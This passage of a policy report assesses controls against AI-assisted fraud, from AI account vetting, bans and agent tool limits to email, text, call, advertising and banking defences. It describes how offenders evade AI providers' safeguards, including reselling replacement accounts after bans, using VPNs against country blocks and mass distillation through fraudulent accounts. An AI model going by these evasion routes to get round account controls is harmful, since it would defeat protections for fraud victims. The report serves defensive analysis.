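But none of these studies counted offenders who gave up. The tests help to estimate *s* in the earlier formula for offenders' takings, the share of attempts that a refusal stops, but they provide almost no evidence about *r*, the share of those attempts that go ahead by another route. An AI company can't easily measure *r* either. If someone stops using their account after a refusal, the company doesn't know whether they have abandoned the fraud or are using another model. For organised groups sending payment requests, *r* is probably high, because they have a strong reason to continue. It may be much lower for people acting on impulse, but they are also the least likely to have a mule account ready.

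## Control of accounts, model access and agents' tools

A refusal depends on what one request or conversation reveals. The company that hosts a model can also decide who gets an account, watch how the customer uses it over weeks or months, and close it. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, the company is a "place manager". A place manager, such as a car-park attendant, is in charge of a place and can keep watch, set limits and turn people away without proving that anyone has committed a crime.

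Unlike a car park attendant, who sees the stolen car leave, an AI company seldom finds out whether anyone sent an email or paid because of it. But the company usually has a record of everything the account has asked for, so it knows more about its customers than most attendants do.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would guard against severe misuse. The company would monitor for attempts to reach dangerous capabilities, reserve those capabilities for vetted users, and perhaps restrict anyone who often triggers the monitors. The paper is about much worse harms than fraud, but a company could use the same measures against fraudsters.

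### Identity checks and tiers of access

AI companies have taken identity checks furthest in cybersecurity. Security teams test servers by trying to break into them, so a model that refuses to help with any break-in is useless to these teams as well as to attackers. A company that knows who is asking can treat the two groups differently.

OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. OpenAI still forbade approved users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a more permissive model for the highest tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets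 access.

According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI at first gave the model only to a few customers in Daybreak Red, its access level for simulated attacks. A lower level, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive work. Google's Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without the usual cyber restrictions.

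SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing started with about 50 participants and grew in June to include power, water and healthcare organisations. A second Anthropic scheme is open to many more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers the scheme has had since October.

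| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

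Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must use multi-factor login and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. These rules guard against people avoiding vetting by stealing the access of someone who has passed it. OpenAI has likewise required phishing-resistant login for its most permissive cyber models since June.

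This makes sense for network intrusions as long as few other models are equally capable. It probably won't work for long, since OpenAI expects such capabilities to spread beyond a few American laboratories. The announcements give the number of people admitted, but not the number of attackers turned away or intrusions prevented.

Writing the payment request takes no comparable capability that a company could restrict. The company would have to check the identity of everyone who wants help with a polite email, which would be absurd. It could instead check only suspicious accounts. Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie in a small number of cases where an account's activity suggests fraud or abuse. Most honest users never face this check, but it happens only after an account has aroused suspicion, and an offender may be able to pay someone else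 to pass it.

### Patterns across many requests

The most detailed public example of how suspicion can arise concerns the copying of models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its answers.

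A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is innocent, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts through their internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It caught MiniMax while the copying was under way, though that campaign ran to more than 13 million exchanges. A gang that writes to 10,000 treasurers would leave much less evidence.

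Still, weak evidence adds up quickly. Suppose that honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 1,000 to one, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a fraudulent account as from an honest one. If the requests are independent, then after *n* of them

odds that the account is fraudulent = 2<sup>*n*</sup> / 1,000.

After one request the odds are 1 to 500, so closing the account would almost certainly be a mistake. After ten requests the odds are about even, and after fifteen they are roughly 33 to 1.

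Real requests are not independent. A consultant who writes fundraising letters for dozens of associations will make the same kind of request every day, so the fifteenth adds little evidence to the first. The company needs a feature that separates the consultant from the fraudster. For the payment request, it could be the number of different people in whose names an account asks for money, since an honest chair writes as one person and the gang writes as hundreds.

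The gang can respond by spreading its requests over many accounts. Fifteen requests from fifteen accounts leave each account at 1 to 500, unless the company can tell that the accounts belong together. Finding links between accounts therefore matters as much as reading the messages. None of this helps against someone who targets a single association they already know, because they make only one request and there is no pattern to detect.

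### Bans and the people who come back

Once a company is confident enough, it can close the account. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, February 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025). Its *System Trust and Reporting* gives totals of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition).

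That is nearly eight times as many bans in half a year, but it doesn't mean that eight times as much crime was prevented. The total includes people who used Claude from unsupported countries or broke other terms, and Anthropic doesn't say how many bans concerned fraud. Growth in users or better detection could explain much of the rise. So could bans that fail to stop offenders, since someone who opens a new account after each ban is counted each time.

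Some offenders return after their accounts are banned. The three companies accused of copying Claude bought access from resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to make it harder to spot. Users can also get around blocks on whole countries. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the users had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

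In the most serious known case, OpenAI banned an account in June 2025, and its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. CP24 (2026) reports that the killer had a second account, despite OpenAI's systems for keeping banned users out. OpenAI discovered it only after the police had released the killer's name.

Neither one case nor the companies' counts of bans show how often banned users return. The counts also omit the usual time between an account's first misuse and its ban. Without those two numbers, nobody can say how much a ban hinders an offender.

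As with the spam shops, much of the cost of a ban depends on how long it keeps the offender out of business. The gang in the earlier example took £120,000 a month, or about £4,000 a day. If it needs an hour to open another free account, a ban costs it about £170. If an identity check stretches this to three days, and the gang can't work in the meantime, the ban costs it £12,000. But a sensible gang would keep spare accounts, and then the delay would cost it almost nothing.

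### Sharing signals

A ban at one company doesn't affect the offender's accounts at others, so companies also share what they find. For example, a lead from WhatsApp started OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian scam network. OpenAI then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. It doesn't know how much money the network's victims lost, so it can't say how much the ban saved.

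Sharing information with banks could be particularly useful for the payment request. If an offender uses a hosted model to tell the treasurer where to send the money, the AI company may have the account number before the victim has paid. A bank that received the number could look for other signs that the account belongs to a money mule. In return, banks could tell the AI company which suspicions proved correct, since it can't learn this from conversations alone.

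Under this proposal, a mistaken report could get an innocent person's account frozen, because an honest treasurer's invoice also contains an account number. The AI company should therefore report only numbers connected with strong evidence of fraud, and the bank should treat the report as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

Companies are more cautious about going to the police. Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" to report an account to the police, according to Seek Your Sounds. It was wary of reporting too much, partly because a visit from the police can be distressing. OpenAI has since changed its rules and said it would now report the account it banned in June 2025. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued that companies shouldn't set such thresholds themselves and called for a national standard.

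A threshold based on physical harm would exclude nearly all fraud, even when the company was certain of it. OpenAI did inform the authorities about the Cambodian network, so it evidently has another route for reporting fraud. Governments request data on very few accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025. In the same period, it received two government requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data, covering 55 accounts. It provided data in nine of the 22 cases.

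### Limits on what agents can do

In the cases so far, the offender asks a model for text. An AI agent can also act through tools such as an email account, a web browser, a phone line, a program that runs code or a means of payment. Whoever runs a tool can limit its use without judging whether any particular message is honest.

| Control | How it works | Situational technique | Use against the payment request |
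|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent gets only the tools its task requires | Control access | An agent that researches associations can't also email them |
| Sending limit | The service caps messages to people the account has never written to | Control tools and weapons | One account can't reach hundreds of treasurers in a day |
| Confirmation before payment | The agent waits for a person to approve the recipient and the sum | Harden targets | A treasurer's own agent can't pay on the strength of an email |
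| Log | The service records which account ordered each action | Strengthen formal surveillance | One treasurer's report can lead to the other recipients |
| Agent identification | Each message carries a mark that the recipient's email provider can trace to an AI company and an account | Reduce anonymity | The email provider knows where to report the sender |

The sending limit shows most clearly why this can work when refusals fail. A model has no good reason to refuse to write "Could you pay the attached invoice by Friday?", but it is unusual for one account to send that sentence to 300 strangers in the names of 300 different chairs. Nobody has to read the message to notice this, and a cap on new recipients slows the sender down even if nobody does. The limits that Cisco Talos proposed for email providers rely on the same reasoning.

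A limit also makes bans and identity checks more effective. Ignoring other costs, an account is worth buying if its price is below

new recipients per day × days before the ban × takings per message.

In the earlier example, each message brought in an average of £12. An account that can message 1,000 strangers a day and lasts five days is therefore worth £60,000. With a limit of 20 strangers a day, it is worth £1,200. Identity checks raise the price of an account, and faster detection reduces the number of days it lasts.

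Even £1,200 may be too much. If a gang can buy a verified account for £100, it will still make a profit unless the limit falls below two strangers a day, which honest users would find intolerable. The limit would still force the gang to find 100 accounts a month to send its 10,000 messages. Whether this stops the gang depends on how many verified accounts are for sale at that price.

The offender can also avoid the agent's email tool by using a few lines of ordinary code to collect text from a model and send it through a separate email service. The AI company's sending limit then has no effect, and any limit has to come from the email service. Permissions constrain an offender only if the company that runs the tools sets them, because an offender who sets up their own agent will grant it every permission.

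Requiring confirmation before payment protects a victim whose own agent handles the bills, because a forged email might deceive the agent as easily as a person. It doesn't hinder offenders using their own agents, because they would confirm the payment. For the association, the agent should show the treasurer the account number and whether anyone has paid it before. Approval by a second officer would be safer still, because a treasurer who approves routine payments all year may stop checking the details.

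Agent identification is the least certain of the five. Honest companies would mark their agents' messages but offenders would not, so marking helps only if email providers treat unmarked automated mail with more suspicion. The mark could carry an account number instead of a name to hide the user's identity from the recipient. Like internet versions of caller ID, the mark would also fail when the offender has hijacked someone else's account.

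### The burden on honest users

Account controls also block some honest people, and a wrong ban does more damage than a wrong refusal because it stops all of a person's work with the model. Anthropic overturned 1,500 of 36,000 appealed bans (4%) in the second half of 2024 and 42,000 of 398,000 (about 11%) in the first half of 2026. The higher rate could mean that the company is making more mistakes or that it has become more willing to correct them.

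The 42,000 are only 0.4% of all bans, but this is not the error rate, because most banned users never appealed. Some were presumably guilty, and others may have given up or opened a new account.

Vetting also favours established organisations. Independent researchers can get only Anthropic's lowest tier, however skilled they are. To apply for the middle tier, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable signs of honesty, but a new firm has to wait even if it could find serious flaws. OpenAI says it wants objective criteria so that it does not have to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves.

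Monitoring requires keeping records, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic requires most members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data. OpenAI may restrict its permissive models for customers whose data it does not keep, or who reach the models through another company's platform. Security firms have chosen to join these programmes, but it is harder to justify linking and storing everyone's conversations to catch a few people who write false payment requests, since those conversations may also cover illness, debts or a divorce.

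Sending limits need less information, because the service only has to know how many strangers an account has written to, not what it wrote. They can also be fairly mild. A club secretary who emails 300 members about the annual meeting has usually written to most of them before, so a limit on writing to strangers would hardly affect the secretary. It would restrict a new charity looking for its first donors much more, and the charity might need a way to apply for a higher limit.

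An offender who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids all of the AI company's controls, but still needs an email service, perhaps a phone number, and a bank account to send messages and receive money. Each of these has a manager who can set limits, whether a person or a model wrote the message. The offender needs none of them for research, because an agent can read an association's public website much as any visitor does.

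## Blocking the contact between offender and victim

After researching an association, an offender still has to reach its treasurer, usually through an email provider, a phone network or a social media platform. Cisco Talos considers this delivery step the best one to disrupt.

| Control | Who can act | What the offender can switch to | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication and bulk limits for email | Email providers; owners of internet domains | A lookalike address; a hijacked account | Some genuine mail lands in spam, and newsletters take more setting up |
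| Register of names that appear on texts | Regulators; phone networks | Ordinary phone numbers; messaging apps | Unregistered organisations look suspicious |
| Limits on SIM cards and on devices that hold many of them | Legislators; phone networks | More cards; business messaging services | A few heavy users reach the cap |
| Blocking of spoofed calls | Phone networks | Another kind of number; calls through apps | Some travellers' calls arrive without a number |
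| Advertiser verification | Platforms; regulators | Rented accounts; other countries | Advertisers have to prove who they are |
| Removal of fake accounts | Platforms | New accounts; hijacked ones | Platforms close some real accounts by mistake |

### Email that passes the checks

Sender authentication tests whether an email comes from the domain in its address, the part after the @ sign. The domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and those servers add a cryptographic signature. The recipient's provider checks the list and the signature and can reject a message that fails.

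Email authentication stops an offender from forging the chair's exact address if the domain's owner has set it up properly, but an offender who uses a lookalike address owns that domain and can authenticate it too. Mail from the chair's hijacked account also passes, as can scam mail sent through a large company's own systems. *Devious phishing campaign hijacks a genuine Meta business feature* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes scam emails sent from Meta's real address. Meta has since added safeguards.

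Bulk limits and filters stop some of the messages that authentication misses. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. It adds that even a filter that was right 99.9% of the time could let through about 15,000 malicious messages.

That success rate is hypothetical, but it illustrates an advantage of blocking messages at delivery. In the earlier example, a gang short of mule accounts sent 100,000 requests a month and lost no income until more than 93% of them failed. An email provider could plausibly block that share of near-identical messages, while a model's refusal policy probably couldn't stop as many because the gang can switch to another model.

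### Names on text messages

A business can send texts under a name instead of a number, and scammers have used this to pose as banks and parcel companies. Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, responded with a register of sender names. IMDA (2022) reports that it began a pilot in August 2021 and brought the full launch forward to March 2022 because text scams were surging. Texts that misused a registered name were then blocked. More than 120 organisations had joined by August 2022.

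IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* reports that scams by text fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But it also gives their share of scam reports as 10% in 2021 and about 8% in that second quarter, a much smaller drop. If other scams stayed level, text scams must have made up nearly a fifth of reports in the last quarter of 2021, about twice the average for the year. Part of the 64% fall was therefore probably the end of an unusual peak.

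Singapore made registration compulsory on 31 January 2023, and phones now show "Likely-SCAM" in place of an unregistered name. IMDA reports that text scams fell by 70% in the next three months. The number of registered organisations rose from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 by December 2023.

Two large falls after two extensions of the scheme are more convincing than one. However, these are before-and-after counts without a comparison group, and they cover only scams that arrived by text, so they would exclude a victim whom the same gang reached through a messaging app.

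Australia started a similar register on 1 July 2026, with a milder label. Networks must mark unregistered names "Unverified" and group those messages in a single thread, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026). A network that breaks the rules risks a penalty of up to A$250,000 for each contravention. The scheme is too new to have produced useful results.

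The new rules burden organisations much like the small association. ACMA's *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) warned that a group that didn't register would have its texts to members placed alongside possible scams. But an offender can text from an ordinary phone number, which the rules don't directly affect (ACMA, 2025).

### Limits on SIM cards

British rules cover ordinary phone numbers too. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026) requires networks to limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send and to block numbers that scammers have used. The government has separately banned SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards so that one person can send messages from many numbers.

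The cap on texts per SIM card and the ban on SIM farms support each other. If a network allows 100 texts per card, a gang needs 100 cards to send 10,000 texts, and without a SIM farm somebody has to keep swapping them. The gang could instead apply for a business messaging account, so the rules also require providers to check new business customers and whether their sender names match their line of business. A hairdresser, for example, should not send texts under the name of a parcel service.

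British networks already block an estimated 600 million scam texts a year, but 40% of mobile users surveyed in February 2026 had received a suspicious message in the previous three months. The number of blocked texts is a poor measure of success because it also rises when scammers send more.

### Calls that display a false number

Phone systems let a caller display a number other than the one they are calling from. A call centre may legitimately do this to show its client's number, while a scammer abroad does it to look local.

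Singapore's networks began blocking calls from abroad that showed false local numbers in December 2022. IMDA counted about 700 million calls from abroad with Singapore's +65 prefix in the first nine months of 2022, and 18 million in the same months of 2023, a fall of 97%. These figures include calls that the networks blocked, so most callers seem to have stopped using false local numbers.

Scammers may have kept calling. The total number of international calls the networks blocked doubled over the same period, to more than 300 million, and only 12 million of those displayed a false Singaporean number. Either scammers switched to other numbers or the networks became better at recognising other unwanted calls.

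Under guidance in force since January 2025, the UK regulator Ofcom tells networks to block most calls from abroad that display a British landline number. It exempted mobile numbers because the caller might be a British customer on holiday. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) estimates that calls from abroad with British mobile numbers outnumber those known to be genuine by about six to one. Some of the rest are legitimate, but Ofcom thinks many are not.

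Ofcom considers it very likely that some gangs moved from landline to mobile numbers. This is plausible, and some networks have reported an increase. But the two companies Ofcom quotes based their 2024 comments on which routes remained open, not on call counts.

From July 2027, networks should hide the mobile number on any such call that they can't verify, but the call will still go through. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar British mobile number, compared with 17% for a withheld number and 8% for an unfamiliar foreign one. If people do what they say, hiding the number would cut scammers' answered calls by about three in ten, which is useful but would still leave most of them.

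Some genuine calls will go unanswered too. Networks can verify calls over 4G and 5G, but when a traveller phones home over an older network, their number may show as withheld. Ofcom considered asking networks to route more of these calls through Britain for checking, but decided the cost was disproportionate. The guidance doesn't cover calls through apps such as WhatsApp.

### Advertisements that pay the platform

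Investment fraud accounted for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, and it can start with an advertisement. When it does, the company best placed to block the contact also earns money from the advertisement.

In late 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This was reported in a series of articles based on internal Meta documents, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements.

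According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspected fraudsters higher prices. If the software's probabilities are accurate, at most one in 20 banned advertisers would be honest. But someone who is 90% likely to be a fraudster can keep advertising. Stone said that tests of the surcharge showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

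Advertiser verification makes it harder for a banned advertiser to return under another name. Taiwan and Singapore require it, and in Meta's own tests it immediately cut scam advertisements there by up to 29%. But many of the blocked advertisements continued to run in other countries. When an advertiser was blocked in Taiwan, Meta's software showed its advertisements more often elsewhere, so the fraud moved without any action by the offender. One internal analysis concluded that the harm would also move to other countries.

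Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls over a year, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. These are before-and-after figures for particular kinds of advertisement. Taiwan had also introduced automated scanning and a public reporting portal, so verification can't account for the whole fall. The threat of fines probably mattered as well, since Meta's staff calculated that refusing to comply would cost more than the company's entire profit in Taiwan.

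Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, a 4.8% loss would be nearly $8 billion a year. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools.

The documents also describe a special team at Meta that cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue coming from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. This rebound is stronger evidence that the crackdown worked than the fall alone would be. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary.

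An offender can also pay an agency in good standing for an advertising account. Horwitz, one of the reporters, told three agencies that he wanted to run banned advertisements promising 10% a week. Each set up an account for a fee of $30 or less and a share of his spending. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 people. Verification would have to cover the business behind an advertisement as well as the agency that places it.

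### Fake and hijacked accounts

Offenders can advertise false profiles for free, and limits on how many messages each account can send may not stop them. In 2022, Meta found a network of at least 100,000 accounts posing as American soldiers and sending millions of messages a week. Five million messages a week would be only about seven a day from each account, which is no more than many ordinary users send. Stopping such a network depends on noticing what the accounts have in common or making them harder to create.

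Users' reports could help, but only if somebody acts on them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

Contact through hijacked accounts is even harder to block. An offender took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment to her friends. One former colleague lost C$40,000, and the offender defrauded at least four others. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down.

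In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission criticises Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically. It suggests verifying advertisers and sharing warning signs with banks. Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### When every message is different

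Some filters look for spelling mistakes, familiar phrases or many copies of the same text. AI makes all three signs less reliable. If a gang sends the same email to 10,000 treasurers, one report can help a provider find the other 9,999, but the provider may identify only the reported email if a model has worded each one differently.

Platforms provide this variety themselves. When Horwitz placed his test advertisements, Meta's AI tool offered ten alternative versions, including new pictures and a line about no longer living paycheck to paycheck. He declined the suggested option of running them all and spending his money on whichever worked best.

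Filters that read the text still have some value, because the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied had to edit AI-written material heavily by hand to get it past the platforms. Better models may reduce that work.

Other controls, such as sending limits and checks on how recently a domain was registered, don't depend on a message's wording. Filters can also look for the parts of a message that are expensive to change. Ofcom's rules, for example, require networks to block texts containing known scam links and phone numbers. A gang can use a model to reword the text for almost nothing, but it still has to get another website or number.

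A hijacked account gets round most of these controls, and it may also contain years of messages from which a model can copy the owner's style. Stronger logins for existing accounts therefore become more important as other accounts become harder to use.

### Training the people who receive the message

When a phishing message is not blocked, the recipient has to decide whether to trust it, and many organisations train their staff to make that decision. In a typical exercise, the organisation sends staff a simulated phishing email and shows a page of advice to anyone who clicks on the link.

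Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails drawn from a set of ten. The health system randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

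Averaged across the ten emails, training reduced the share of employees who clicked by 1.7 percentage points. About 14% of the control group clicked, compared with 12% of the trained groups, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. Click rates varied far more between emails, from under 2% for a notice about the employee's Outlook password to almost 31% for one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

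The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish training may be more careful anyway. The researchers also found no significant link between clicking and how recently an employee had taken the compulsory annual security course, although they had not randomised when employees took it.

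Ho and colleagues cite a smaller experiment in which emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing another phishing test worked as well as training. Perhaps people mainly need reminding that phishing exists.

An accident during the main study allows a rough comparison between training and filtering. The health system had set its email software to let the simulated phishing messages through, but in two of the months it got the settings wrong for one group of employees. The software quarantined nearly all the simulated messages sent to that group, whereas training reduced clicks by about an eighth. Microsoft's filter may have recognised emails from a well-known training company, so real phishing would probably get through more often.

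AI will probably make the usual advice less useful, since trainees learn to look for clumsy language, among other signs, and AI can avoid it. The payment request doesn't even need a link. Routinely phoning the chair to confirm the request is more promising, but the hospital experiment measured only clicks, so it can't show how reliably busy people would make the call.

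## Payment and cash-out

Once the treasurer approves the payment, the money can leave the association's account within seconds. The offender still has to cash it out, which may take several more transfers. A bank or another company has a chance to stop the money at each transfer, but seldom knows about the email that started the crime.

| Stage | Who can stop the money | How long they have |
|---|---|---|
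| The treasurer approves the transfer | Treasurer; second signatory; the association's bank | Until the bank releases the payment |
| The money arrives in a mule account | The mule's bank | Until somebody sends it on, perhaps minutes |
| It passes through further accounts | Each receiving bank, if an earlier one warns it | Perhaps minutes at each account |
| Somebody withdraws cash or buys cryptocurrency | Bank; cryptocurrency exchange | Until the cash or coins leave |
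| A laundering service converts what is left | Police; an exchange that recognises the coins | Possibly weeks, but only while a company that can freeze the coins holds them |

These times are rough because they depend on how fast the gang works and how soon the treasurer notices. The most informative attempt to cut offenders off from their payments targeted shops that advertised through spam, and involved neither mules nor AI.

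### Closing the shops' accounts

A shop that takes card payments needs an account at a bank, and that bank has to cover refunds if the shop vanishes and customers dispute their payments. Banks that accept risky sellers therefore hold back part of the takings, commonly 10% for 90 to 180 days. A seller that loses its account may lose this money too. In the earlier example of a shop taking $1,000 a day, five days without an account cost $5,000. Losing a 10% holdback built up over 180 days would add $18,000 to the loss.

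In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on risky sellers, and brand owners began to complain about individual accounts. A brand owner would buy something from a suspect site and send the evidence to the card network. The network identified the site's bank and told it to act or risk a fine.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. The researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and the payments went through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints by brand owners, including the dates and the accounts named. In all but a handful of cases, an account named in a complaint fell out of use within 30 days.

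The researchers then checked what happened the next time they ordered from a programme that had stopped using an account.

| Next purchase from the programme | 48 accounts named in complaints | 185 other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

All 233 accounts had gone out of use, so the table compares what sellers did afterwards. Complaints mostly pushed them to another bank and barely changed the overall share that stopped selling. But the results differed between software sellers and pharmacies. For software, no further purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 accounts named in complaints went out of use, compared with 8 of the 44 other accounts. For pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints did not make a pharmacy more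 likely to disappear.

These are small numbers, and one programme could contribute several accounts. Some sellers had also learned to screen out test buyers, so a refused order did not always mean that the seller had no bank. The collapse of the software trade is more convincing because a forum participant reported at the time that all the software programmes had closed.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to persistence. One large software manufacturer pursued every software programme and then each new account the programme opened, so even a bank that specialised in risky customers could see that such a client would bring immediate trouble. A Latvian bank that served several of the programmes was also caught up in a banking crisis in the same month, so the manufacturer's efforts don't explain the whole difference.

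The pharmacies were more profitable and more sophisticated, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic equivalents to give brand owners less to complain about. Others disguised their business with false payment codes, such as those for cosmetics or groceries. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for medicines, but in the last two months of the study almost 70% carried a false one.

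Sellers who tried to evade these measures lost business. One programme began demanding photo identification from new customers to keep out test buyers, and one of its marketers complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Software sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards had little success because their customers were used to paying by card.

### What changes when the victim makes the transfer

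An offender who poses as an association's chair also has to reveal an account to get paid. The treasurer in the April attempt could have reported that account to a bank without losing anything. The fictitious organisations that Cisco Talos proposes could also collect account numbers by pretending they would pay, which would be cheaper than the researchers' test purchases.

However, a response within 30 days would be far too slow for a mule account, which has served its purpose as soon as the money moves on. The gang also loses less when the account is closed than a shop loses when its card account is closed, because a mule account has no holdback. The gang loses whatever is still in the account and has to find another mule.

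The shops' banks also had a strong reason to act, since they owed refunds to cardholders and risked fines. A mule's bank often has no such reason. Before October 2024, a UK bank that received stolen money generally did not have to compensate a victim who had approved the transfer. The rule that changed this is the closest test of whether pressure on banks also works against this kind of fraud.

The spam results apply more directly to fake shops and investment sites that take card payments. These sites need an account that keeps working, and a bank or brand owner can identify that account by making a test purchase.

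### Checking the payee's name

British banks call fraud in which the victim approves the transfer "authorised push payment" (APP) fraud. One defence is a payee-name check, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, notes that the largest banks introduced the check from 2020, covering around 90% of relevant transactions. Other firms joined in 2023 and 2024.

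The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, divides authorised fraud into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay somebody genuine, such as a solicitor, but the money goes to a criminal. In the second, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, who turns out to be dishonest. A name check can expose the first kind of fraud, but usually not the second.

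The figures fit this explanation. Losses from redirected payments fell from over £210 million in 2020, more than half of authorised losses, to £139 million in 2025. Losses to dishonest payees more than doubled over the same period, to £437 million. The name check probably contributed to the fall, although banks also introduced warnings and better monitoring. Some offenders may have moved to frauds that the check can't expose.

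UK Finance's closest category to the false payment request is "CEO fraud", which it counts as redirection. Losses from CEO fraud fell to £5.6 million in 2025. But checking the payee's name against the account may not stop a false request, because an offender who writes as the chair may choose both. If the email asks the treasurer to pay a contractor called J. Smith, and the mule is called J. Smith, the names match. The check helps when the offender names a supplier the association already uses, because the mule's account is unlikely to carry that name.

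The treasurer would therefore need a different warning, such as "you have never paid this account before". A matching name could even do harm if the treasurer takes it as proof that the request is genuine.

### Holding a suspicious payment

A bank can also hold a payment while it contacts the customer. Several firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff phone customers about risky payments to try to "break the spell". A hold could work well for the association, because the treasurer may speak to the real chair in the meantime. It is less likely to help someone who has trusted a supposed partner or investment adviser for months. The offender can use a model to keep reassuring the victim during the hold, at almost no cost.

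Branch staff do something similar in person. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, they learn to spot signs that a customer may be being defrauded and to call the police. UK Finance credits the scheme with 12,034 emergency calls and £58.8 million kept from criminals in 2025, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, a couple who had paid £16,000 for work on their gutters came back to the bank for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. The scheme doesn't cover a treasurer who pays from a phone, because branch staff aren't involved in the payment.

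Holding every payment would be wasteful. Suppose a hold costs an honest customer £3, as in the earlier cash-out example, and leads a quarter of victims to cancel a £2,000 payment. Holding a fraudulent payment then saves £500 on average, which covers the cost of holding about 167 honest ones.

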